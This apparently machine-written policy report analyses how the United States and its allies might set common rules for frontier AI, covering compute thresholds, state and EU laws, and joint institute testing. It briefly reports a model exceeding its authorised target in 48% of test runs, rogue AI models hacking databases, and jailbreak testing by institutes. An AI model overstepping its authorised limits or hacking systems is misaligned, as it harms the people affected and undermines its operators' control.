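# Common rules for frontier AI among the United States and its allies, and the risk of rival AI blocs

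## Frontier models, the countries that make them and the countries that depend on them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. It can write software, analyse laboratory data, draft a contract and operate a computer, and businesses and governments around the world have begun to rely on models made by others. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and the strongest of them are American, so the US government has power over which models other countries may use. In June 2026, it ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, and it later lifted the restriction. Governments and researchers are now debating whether the United States and its allies could replace such decisions with common rules. These would be requirements on frontier developers that several countries apply in the same or an accepted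 equivalent form.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 as its most capable model. By mid-November, the company's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well at roughly 15% of the cost per task, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. All three companies are American. Because the frontier moves so quickly, a law that applies to "frontier models" needs some way of deciding, almost month by month, which models those are.

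Public rankings also leave out models that companies do not release to the public. Anthropic's most advanced model, Mythos, was available only to selected users, including governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, while the public got Fable, a more limited version. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026), notes that the June order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced this wider access.

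### Remote access, weights and chips

Most users never have their own copy of a frontier model. They type into a website, or their software sends requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers send back an answer. The developer can close an account at any time, and its government can order it to do so. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered access to 45 of them through an API, the most common type of access.

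A model is a set of files containing the numbers that training produced, called parameters or weights. Some developers publish these weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the "open-weight" model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) points out that companies and governments can customize such a model and run it on their own systems. A government can forbid a developer to publish weights, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

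Running a large model's weights takes a data centre with many chips. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. A data centre also does not necessarily belong to the country it is in. Stanford HAI records that Google plans to spend $6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in Germany and that Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India. An American company will control the machines in both cases.

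Suppose a tax office in an allied country uses Claude over the internet. An order from Washington to Anthropic can stop the office's work the same afternoon. If the office instead runs an open-weight model on servers rented from an American cloud company, the order would have to go to the cloud company. If it runs that model on its own machines, it can carry on, though it will still need permission to buy the next generation of chips.

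### Who has the models, chips, talent and money

Only China's models come close to those of the United States, and how close depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

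Other testers have found wider gaps. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at hacking and six to seven months behind. Axios judged in July that Kimi K3 might have erased the American lead, but within days a joint British and American test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 well below the latest frontier models at hacking. These estimates cover different models and skills, so they do not form a trend, but they do suggest that China lags by months rather than years, and by more in hacking than in general ability.

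Every other country is much further behind. The table gives Stanford HAI's figures for 2025. "Notable models" are those that Epoch AI's curators chose for technical advances, historical significance or citations. "Authors and inventors" are people whom the data firm Zeki identified from their research, datasets and models. A dash means the published chart gives no figure.

| Country | Notable models | Private AI investment (US$ billion) | AI authors and inventors |
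|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 285.9 | 220,520 |
| China | 30 | 12.4 | – |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 5.9 | 34,370 |
| France | 1 | 4.4 | 18,820 |
| Canada | 1 | 4.3 | 31,450 |
| India | – | 4.1 | 50,460 |
| Germany | – | 3.9 | 48,520 |
| Saudi Arabia | – | 2.0 | 3,430 |
| South Korea | 5 | 1.8 | 5,960 |
| Japan | – | 1.1 | 6,280 |

The United States accounts for about 83% of the world's private AI investment, but this share somewhat overstates its lead over China because it excludes state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, which would still leave China far below the American total. Recent annual state spending may well be higher, since in March 2025 China announced a $138 billion fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

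Computing power is about as unevenly distributed as money. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for the rest of the world. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, makes almost all the leading chips.

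Smuggling may partly explain why China trails by only a few months with a tenth of the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure is about a third of all the computing power there. Chinese developers can also rent capacity abroad, and they can train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. A country's share of chips is a poor guide to how good its best model is, but probably a better guide to how many people it can serve. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

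The rest of the world does better in talent than in any other resource. India and Germany each have close to a quarter as many AI authors and inventors as the United States, and Switzerland and Singapore have more per inhabitant than any other country. Zeki's data do not cover China, so the table cannot show how China compares with the United States, but Chinese work made up 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, most steeply in the past year, although more still arrive than leave.

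### Why governments treat these models as a security matter

A model that can find and repair flaws in software can also exploit them. Li Shuiqing (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi that OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's risk framework. Less expensive models also pose this danger. Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

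The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could guide a novice through steps that used to need a trained specialist, so more people could attempt an attack. There is less public evidence for this risk than for hacking, partly because a realistic test would be dangerous to run or publish.

Loss of control means that a model acts outside its instructions in ways that its operators cannot stop or undo. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target its operators authorised. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards; GPT-6 Astra never did. Overstepping in a test is far from catastrophic, but it is a small-scale failure of the same kind, so a government has reason to care whether foreign developers look for it.

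Export controls are one tool that governments already had for dangerous technology. They require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign recipients, and officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. In AI, the main example is the American restriction on advanced chips for China. Epoch AI explains that it covers physical shipments of chips into China, but Chinese customers may generally use chips remotely in data centres elsewhere, subject to sanctions lists and limits on the end use.

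AI safety or security institutes, a newer kind of body, supply technical knowledge. These government organisations test advanced models and study their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. The joint examination of Kimi K3 is more relevant to common rules because two allied governments evaluated the same model together and published a single finding.

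### Allies and middle powers

Strictly, an ally is a state that has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. The other NATO members qualify, as do Japan, South Korea and Australia. "Middle power" is a looser term. In AI policy it means a country that has real economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI on its own. This definition covers countries as different as Britain and Brazil. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that such countries can keep some technological independence if they act together. Several important countries fit one or both labels poorly.

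Japan is clearly a U.S. ally, and despite its large economy it is a middle power in AI. Private investors put less money into Japanese AI companies than into Singaporean ones in 2025, and Epoch AI found in May of that year that Japan, like Germany and France, played only a marginal role in large AI computing clusters.

India has nuclear weapons, the world's largest population and more AI authors and inventors than any other country in the table except the United States. It also had the largest net loss of these specialists to emigration in 2025 of any country Zeki tracked. India has no defence treaty with Washington and has long avoided formal alliances, so an agreement confined to allies would leave out one of the largest groups of AI specialists in the world.

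Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cooperate closely with the American military without belonging to a NATO-style alliance. They have few researchers, and their influence in AI comes from capital. The Emirati investment company MGX, for instance, is a partner in Stargate, a venture with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle that plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in data centres in the United States by 2029. For Washington, the two countries are closer to important customers and investors than to allies, and the governments negotiating common rules would have to decide whether that is enough for them to join.

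The European Union makes binding law for 27 countries, including law on AI, so it counts as a single party in a negotiation over rules, and an influential one. But it is not a state and has no army, and a few of its members, such as Austria and Ireland, are outside NATO. Europe is short of capital and chips far more than of people. The eight EU members in Zeki's country count have about 120,500 AI authors and inventors, more than half the American number, while private AI investment in the whole of Europe was $20.9 billion in 2025, about 7% of the American figure.

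Middle powers also differ in what they could withhold in return. Winter-Levy separates countries with a firm place in the frontier AI supply chain from those that mainly feel the effects of the technology. South Korea, with a large semiconductor industry and five notable models of its own, has more to bargain with than its modest investment total suggests.

This leaves three questions. Can the United States and its allies agree on common rules when the United States makes nearly all the models and its allies mostly use them? Why would a country with so large a lead prefer unilateral control, deciding alone who may build, use or export a frontier model? If it does, what can the countries that depend on it do to change the decision or manage without those models?

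## What common rules would contain and how far national laws already agree

Governments can coordinate on frontier AI loosely, by endorsing the same principles, or tightly, by having a joint body decide which models companies may release. Between these extremes, they can agree on test methods, accept one another's tests, or write the same duties into their laws. Agreeing on principles or test methods only prepares for common rules, since neither requires developers to do anything.

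### Five degrees of coordination

Shared principles are aims that governments endorse without binding themselves to particular acts. A government might agree that developers should assess severe risks before they release a model, but it gives up almost nothing, because it still decides what counts as an assessment. The commitment is so vague that the only breach others could identify is a government doing nothing at all. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, is an example. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework goes a little further, because participating companies publish answers to the same questions.

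Shared test methods are agreed procedures for measuring what a model can do. A test of hacking ability, for example, has to specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how examiners score the result. A state that adopts a shared method can no longer choose its own, and it gives up some secrecy because its partners need to see the test. Government institutes can check each other by running the same test on the same model. The British and American institutes came close to this with Kimi K3, and an international network of institutes works on common methods. Even with a shared method, two governments could agree that a model scored badly and still disagree about whether to allow its release.

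Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test or approval of a model in place of its own. It relies on the skill and honesty of foreign officials but can keep its own law, including its own standard for what is safe enough. Each country's authority audits the other's testers.

Legal duties match when several countries impose the same obligations on developers, such as reporting a serious incident to the authorities within fifteen days. If one country changes its law alone, the duties no longer match. National regulators and courts check whether companies comply. Checking the states themselves is harder, because a foreign government can read a statute but may not be able to tell whether the regulator enforces it. Identical laws also may not save developers any work, because two countries with the same testing requirement can each insist on running the test.

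A joint body with power to license or stop a model would take that decision away from national governments. Its refusal would bind every member, including the developer's home country. The European Union has such an arrangement for aircraft, with a single agency certifying designs for all member states. An AI equivalent would need inspectors with access to unreleased models and test records, and probably to data centres. The United States would have the most to give up, since most of the companies are American. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a single body with the power to restrict dangerous models, but with the United States in charge, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

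States do not have to move through these arrangements in order. Two countries with different laws can recognise each other's tests, as long as both laws require the same information.

### How mutual recognition works

Medicines are a useful precedent. The United States and the EU both inspect drug factories, including those abroad that supply their markets, and for years each sent inspectors to plants the other had already examined. They signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but the part on drug factories never came fully into operation. In 2017 they amended it and began to assess each other's inspectorates. The EU had to assess only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while the FDA had to assess the authorities of every member state, and it finished with Slovakia in July 2019.

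Since then each side has normally relied on the other's inspection reports, and European importers no longer have to repeat quality tests on each batch of the covered medicines from American factories. Both sides kept the right to inspect a plant themselves. The agreement was probably politically possible because it covers the evidence about a factory and still lets each government decide whether to approve a drug.

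Suppose the United States and Britain wanted to do the same for tests of hacking ability, and both had laws requiring such a test before a frontier model's release. The arrangement would work roughly as follows.

1. The two governments agree on what they will recognise: which capability, which kinds of model, and which official bodies may run or supervise the test.
2. Each government examines the other's testing body, looking at its methods, its staff, its independence from developers and how well it protects model weights.
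3. A developer submits its model to the institute in its home country.
4. The institute sends its partner a report that identifies the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the conditions of the test.
5. The partner accepts the report in place of its own test and applies its own law to the result.
6. If the developer changes the model or an incident casts doubt on the report, the partner can ask for more information, run its own test or suspend recognition.

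The last step would matter more for AI than for medicines. A drug factory may run the same process for years, but a developer can change a model's safeguards overnight and release a stronger version within weeks. The governments would have to agree on how large a change invalidates an earlier test report.

Secrecy is another difficulty, because the main American test of frontier models' hacking ability will be classified. Britain could hardly accept a result without knowing what the test measured. Close intelligence partners might get access to the method, but India or Brazil probably would not.

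The larger obstacle at the moment is that the US government does not require a test, so allies have no official American result to accept. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes filling this gap with a statutory AI security review agency that would have emergency powers and a path toward mutual recognition with allies. Even then, because American companies make nearly all frontier models, allies would mostly be accepting American tests, and Washington would seldom need to accept theirs. An ally would therefore have good reason to insist on seeing the evidence behind a test and on keeping its right to retest.

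### The laws in force, duty by duty

The most detailed comparison of existing rules, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, covers nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026, including the EU's rules, six American state bills and the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. All nine require developers to write a safety framework that explains how they manage severe risks, publish at least a redacted version, assess the risks of their models and take measures to reduce them. Nearly all also require developers to protect model weights against theft.

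The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". These duties are broadly worded, and a code of practice spells out how a company can meet them. Companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must still show in some other way that they comply with the act. In the United States, the closest counterparts are California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

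| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Duties apply; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of models designated individually | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that earn over $500 million a year |
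| Risk assessment | Required, including risks to society such as large-scale manipulation | Required for catastrophic risks | Required for catastrophic risks |
| Outside testing | Required by the code, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
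| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Power to halt a release | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None | None |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU penalty is $1.5 billion, about 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. EU law therefore gives such a developer a much stronger incentive to document its risk assessment carefully, even where California imposes nearly the same duty.

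Lawmakers have repeatedly put outside testing into bills and then taken it out. According to CSIS, New York's legislature included a requirement in the first version of its bill and dropped it after industry opposition, while California's added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The European code requires outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find qualified experts. Companies objected that even this went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the code's work on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". Illinois went further than California or New York by making third-party evaluation compulsory in SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts as the third enacted state law on frontier models.

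American state laws and EU rules may differ more in how they define harm than in any single duty. The state laws focus on catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, a serious cybersecurity breach, and violations of fundamental rights. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI models, one of which involved OpenAI. This is probably because the law's incident categories mostly require death, injury or a catastrophe, and a model can break into a database without causing any of these. The European code calls for serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days.

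Most of the remaining allies are further from binding rules. Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with the companies. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025, the government asks companies to cooperate and can investigate and give guidance, but it cannot impose fines. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025, leaving the country with a voluntary code and a safety institute.

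South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The threshold is 10^26 training operations, as in California. The maximum fine is 30 million won, only about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act is one of the few national laws that an agreement with the EU could build on, but for now it works more like guidance with a legal basis.

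CSIS doubts that the "Brussels effect", the usual explanation, accounts for the similarities between rules written in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany. Under that effect, companies and foreign governments adopt European rules because the EU's market is so large. But the first influential compute threshold came from President Biden's executive order of 2023, and many of the same people then worked on several texts. Bengio supported an earlier Californian bill before he joined the work on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead the code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that shaped SB 53. The same few companies also lobbied everywhere the rules were written.

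This makes the agreement easier to extend, but also less impressive. Legislators converged on measures that leading developers had already adopted, at least on paper, and dropped those they resisted. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it and none of the later state laws revived the idea. A published framework also does not guarantee much in practice. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities related to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

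There is still a case for starting with these modest duties. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that governments know too little about frontier risks to write detailed rules and should first make companies produce the evidence. Companies would design and disclose their own safeguards, and public bodies would verify the disclosures. If that is right, common reporting forms and a common definition of an incident would be useful even before governments agree on which tests a model must pass. But this approach works only if someone verifies the disclosures, and the laws agree least on outside testing.

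### The federal position in the United States

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so the binding safety duties on American developers come from the states. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a task force to challenge such laws in court and set out possible limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws were "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace them with a light national framework.

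After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because of the model's skill at finding software flaws, the White House briefly considered a mandatory review. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order Trump signed on 2 June was much milder.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary for developers, who may ask whether a model qualifies and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that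 part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

The order therefore creates a test that companies do not have to take. It covers only hacking, whereas the Californian law also covers biological weapons and loss of control. CAISI examines a wider range of risks than the order covers, and five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let it evaluate models before release. But a company could leave these agreements too.

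Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to block foreign access to two Anthropic models. The US government had no regular procedure for reviewing a model, but it was willing to use an emergency power to restrict one. Allies therefore cannot point to a federal standard that a model has met or predict when the government will intervene.

Two drafts in Congress would change this. One is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June as a discussion draft. It would require frontier developers to accept third-party audits and would protect whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Companies would also have to report incidents to federal regulators, and each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*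 (2026). In exchange, the draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but states could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that objects that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Senate negotiators' draft is stronger in one respect. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The industry is divided over the power to block models. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

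A federal law would help the United States agree on common rules with its allies in a way that state laws cannot. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and they need the consent of Congress for other agreements with foreign powers. California can copy a European definition into its own law, but it cannot negotiate mutual recognition with the EU. The House draft's compulsory audits would also bring American law closer to the European code than SB 53 does. Critics tend to see federal override of state laws as deregulation, and it could be if Congress replaced those laws with something weaker. The least helpful outcome for allies would be an override with no federal duties, since the United States would then have no binding safety rules to match with theirs.

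SB 53 contains a small example of one jurisdiction deferring to another. California's emergency services office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state rule too. No similar provision exists for foreign rules, but a legislature could write one without waiting for a treaty.

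### Why compute thresholds are a weak basis for common rules

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of computing operations used to train a model. Training the same model more slowly on fewer chips doesn't change the count. For a standard language model, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 8 × 10^25 operations.

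An American company that released that model in both the United States and the EU would face different duties in each. The model is at eight times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk. The company must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. It can try to rebut the presumption, but the duties apply until it succeeds. In California, the same model is at 80% of the 10^26 threshold, so SB 53 does not treat it as a frontier model. The model also falls below the threshold in New York's law and the threshold for safety duties in South Korea's.

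A little more training would bring the model under California's SB 53. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, so another 2.1 × 10^25 operations would raise the total to 1.01 × 10^26, above the law's threshold, though the model might be hardly more dangerous than before. Mutual recognition would not help while the model remained between the EU and Californian thresholds, because California would have no test or report for the EU to recognise.

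By CSIS's count of Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026, about fifteen models were between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and only three were above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three date from 2025 and lost the lead long ago. If the estimates are right, the American threshold applied to three outdated models and missed better ones.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. The figures include reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to a clarification reported on the forum LessWrong (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). These models would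 therefore stay below California's threshold even if a regulator counted the later stages of training.

The disclosure weakens the case for compute thresholds. A model can be among the best in the world and still fall below the threshold meant to identify such models. Thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. The commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that new methods made each operation roughly three times as effective in 2026. If so, a model that once took 2.4 × 10^26 operations would take 8 × 10^25, and the American laws would no longer cover it, even though its abilities were the same. And if specialists had been overestimating Anthropic's compute, a foreign regulator could not safely rely on outside estimates to catch a developer that reported too little.

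National governments can adjust for this. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. An international agreement would be slower to change, since every party would have to accept a new number, and countries with developers just above the proposed threshold would have reason to delay.

Adopting the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations everywhere would help for now, and Anthropic has proposed that figure for American law. But many Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, in a phrase quoted by backslashN, and the amount needed will probably keep falling. A lower threshold also covers more models that nobody worries about. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so it would be covered in 2026 even though far better models are free to download.

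There are still good reasons to keep a compute threshold in some form. A company knows how much compute it plans to use before training begins, while a regulator can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Compute is also a number, so governments that disagree about how to measure danger can still agree on it. Small developers can show that they are exempt at no cost. The disclosure also concerns most Claude models, not necessarily all. In reply to backslashN, Nesov notes that it is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the most capable ones, having used more than 10^26. If the most dangerous abilities still appear first in the largest training runs, a high threshold would cover the first models to have them, but not the models trained with less compute that catch up a year or so later. Kaplan himself still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

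An alternative is to regulate by capability. The June executive order does this for hacking, using the classified test to decide which models are covered. A capability threshold targets the danger directly and still applies when training becomes cheaper. However, it depends on the quality of the test. Examiners who give a model too few attempts or poor tools will underestimate it, and countries with different tests will set the threshold at different levels. This is one reason shared test methods matter more than they might seem to.

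Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) combines the two approaches. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic also expects a capability threshold later. The largest developers can easily exceed the spending figure. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Accountants already audit such figures, and a company cannot escape the rule by training more efficiently.

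OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, so it avoids the main fault of a compute threshold. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Governments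 could learn a lot about the pace of development from these figures, but the figures come from inside the company, so outsiders could trust them only with inspectors on site.

If the allies wanted to begin soon, company size would probably work best as the main trigger, with compute as an early warning and capability tests to decide which duties apply. But a size test would miss a state-funded laboratory with no revenue, or a start-up that trained a dangerous model cheaply and published the weights. The allies would therefore also need a power like the EU's to designate a single model, and they would have to decide which of them could use it against another member's company.

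## What governments have agreed together so far

Since 2023 the United States and its allies have discussed frontier AI at summits, in the G7 and through their testing institutes, and most of these meetings have produced a text. Nearly all the texts are political statements, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking them and no court can order a government to keep them. Their value depends on who signed and on whether anyone promised an action specific enough that others would notice if it didn't happen. The main treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no duties specific to frontier models.

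### The summits of 2023 to 2025

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, according to Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*. The UK government's summary says they agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse of frontier AI or from unintended problems in controlling it. They also promised to cooperate on research and keep meeting, which required no concessions from either the United States or China.

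The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a more specific text, with fewer signatures. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China, accepted that frontier models could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the next summit. Sixteen companies separately promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

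When leaders met in Paris in February 2025, the final statement contained no shared thresholds. The French hosts had shifted the agenda toward investment and wide access to AI. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed the statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government had almost the opposite complaint, that the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

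### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan held the presidency, and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the G7 added a reporting framework so that people could see which companies follow the code. The framework is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A company answers standard questions on topics such as how it identifies risks, secures its systems and organises oversight, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website.

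Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, and 31 had answered a revised version by October 2026, as Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Seven were Japanese each time, so all the growth came from other countries. Sixty-nine countries and the EU belong to a "Friends Group" of governments that support the process's aims, but members do not have to make their companies report.

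Companies write these reports about themselves, and nobody checks them against internal test records. A developer that stays out faces no penalty, and one that answers evasively risks only embarrassment. Unlike EU and Californian law, the framework offers a single form that serves several governments at once. For it to become a common rule, each country would have to make the report compulsory and give some authority the right to see the evidence behind it. Making the report compulsory would be fairly easy, because EU and Californian law already require developers to record much of the same information. Companies would probably fight giving an authority access to the evidence, as they fought compulsory outside testing in New York and California.

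### What the institutes learned by testing together

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their public AI institutes, seeking "complementarity and interoperability" in the institutes' technical work, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. The resulting network first met in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had done with their own institutes earlier that year.

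Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint test, in November 2024. Several institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for academic knowledge, ability in different languages, and a tendency to invent details when answering from a document it was given. The most useful finding was that small differences in method, such as how an institute set up the model, could change the scores. Two governments might therefore report different results for the same model even if neither had made a mistake.

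Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, which covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes wrote or translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and a second AI model then graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI grader's reliability also varied. This matters for mutual recognition, because a Kenyan regulator who accepted a foreign test run only in English would know little about how the model behaves in Kiswahili.

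In the third exercise, later in 2025, the institutes moved on to testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking. The institutes tested both open and closed models, mainly to learn how to run such tests well, so the results do not rank the models by how dangerous they are.
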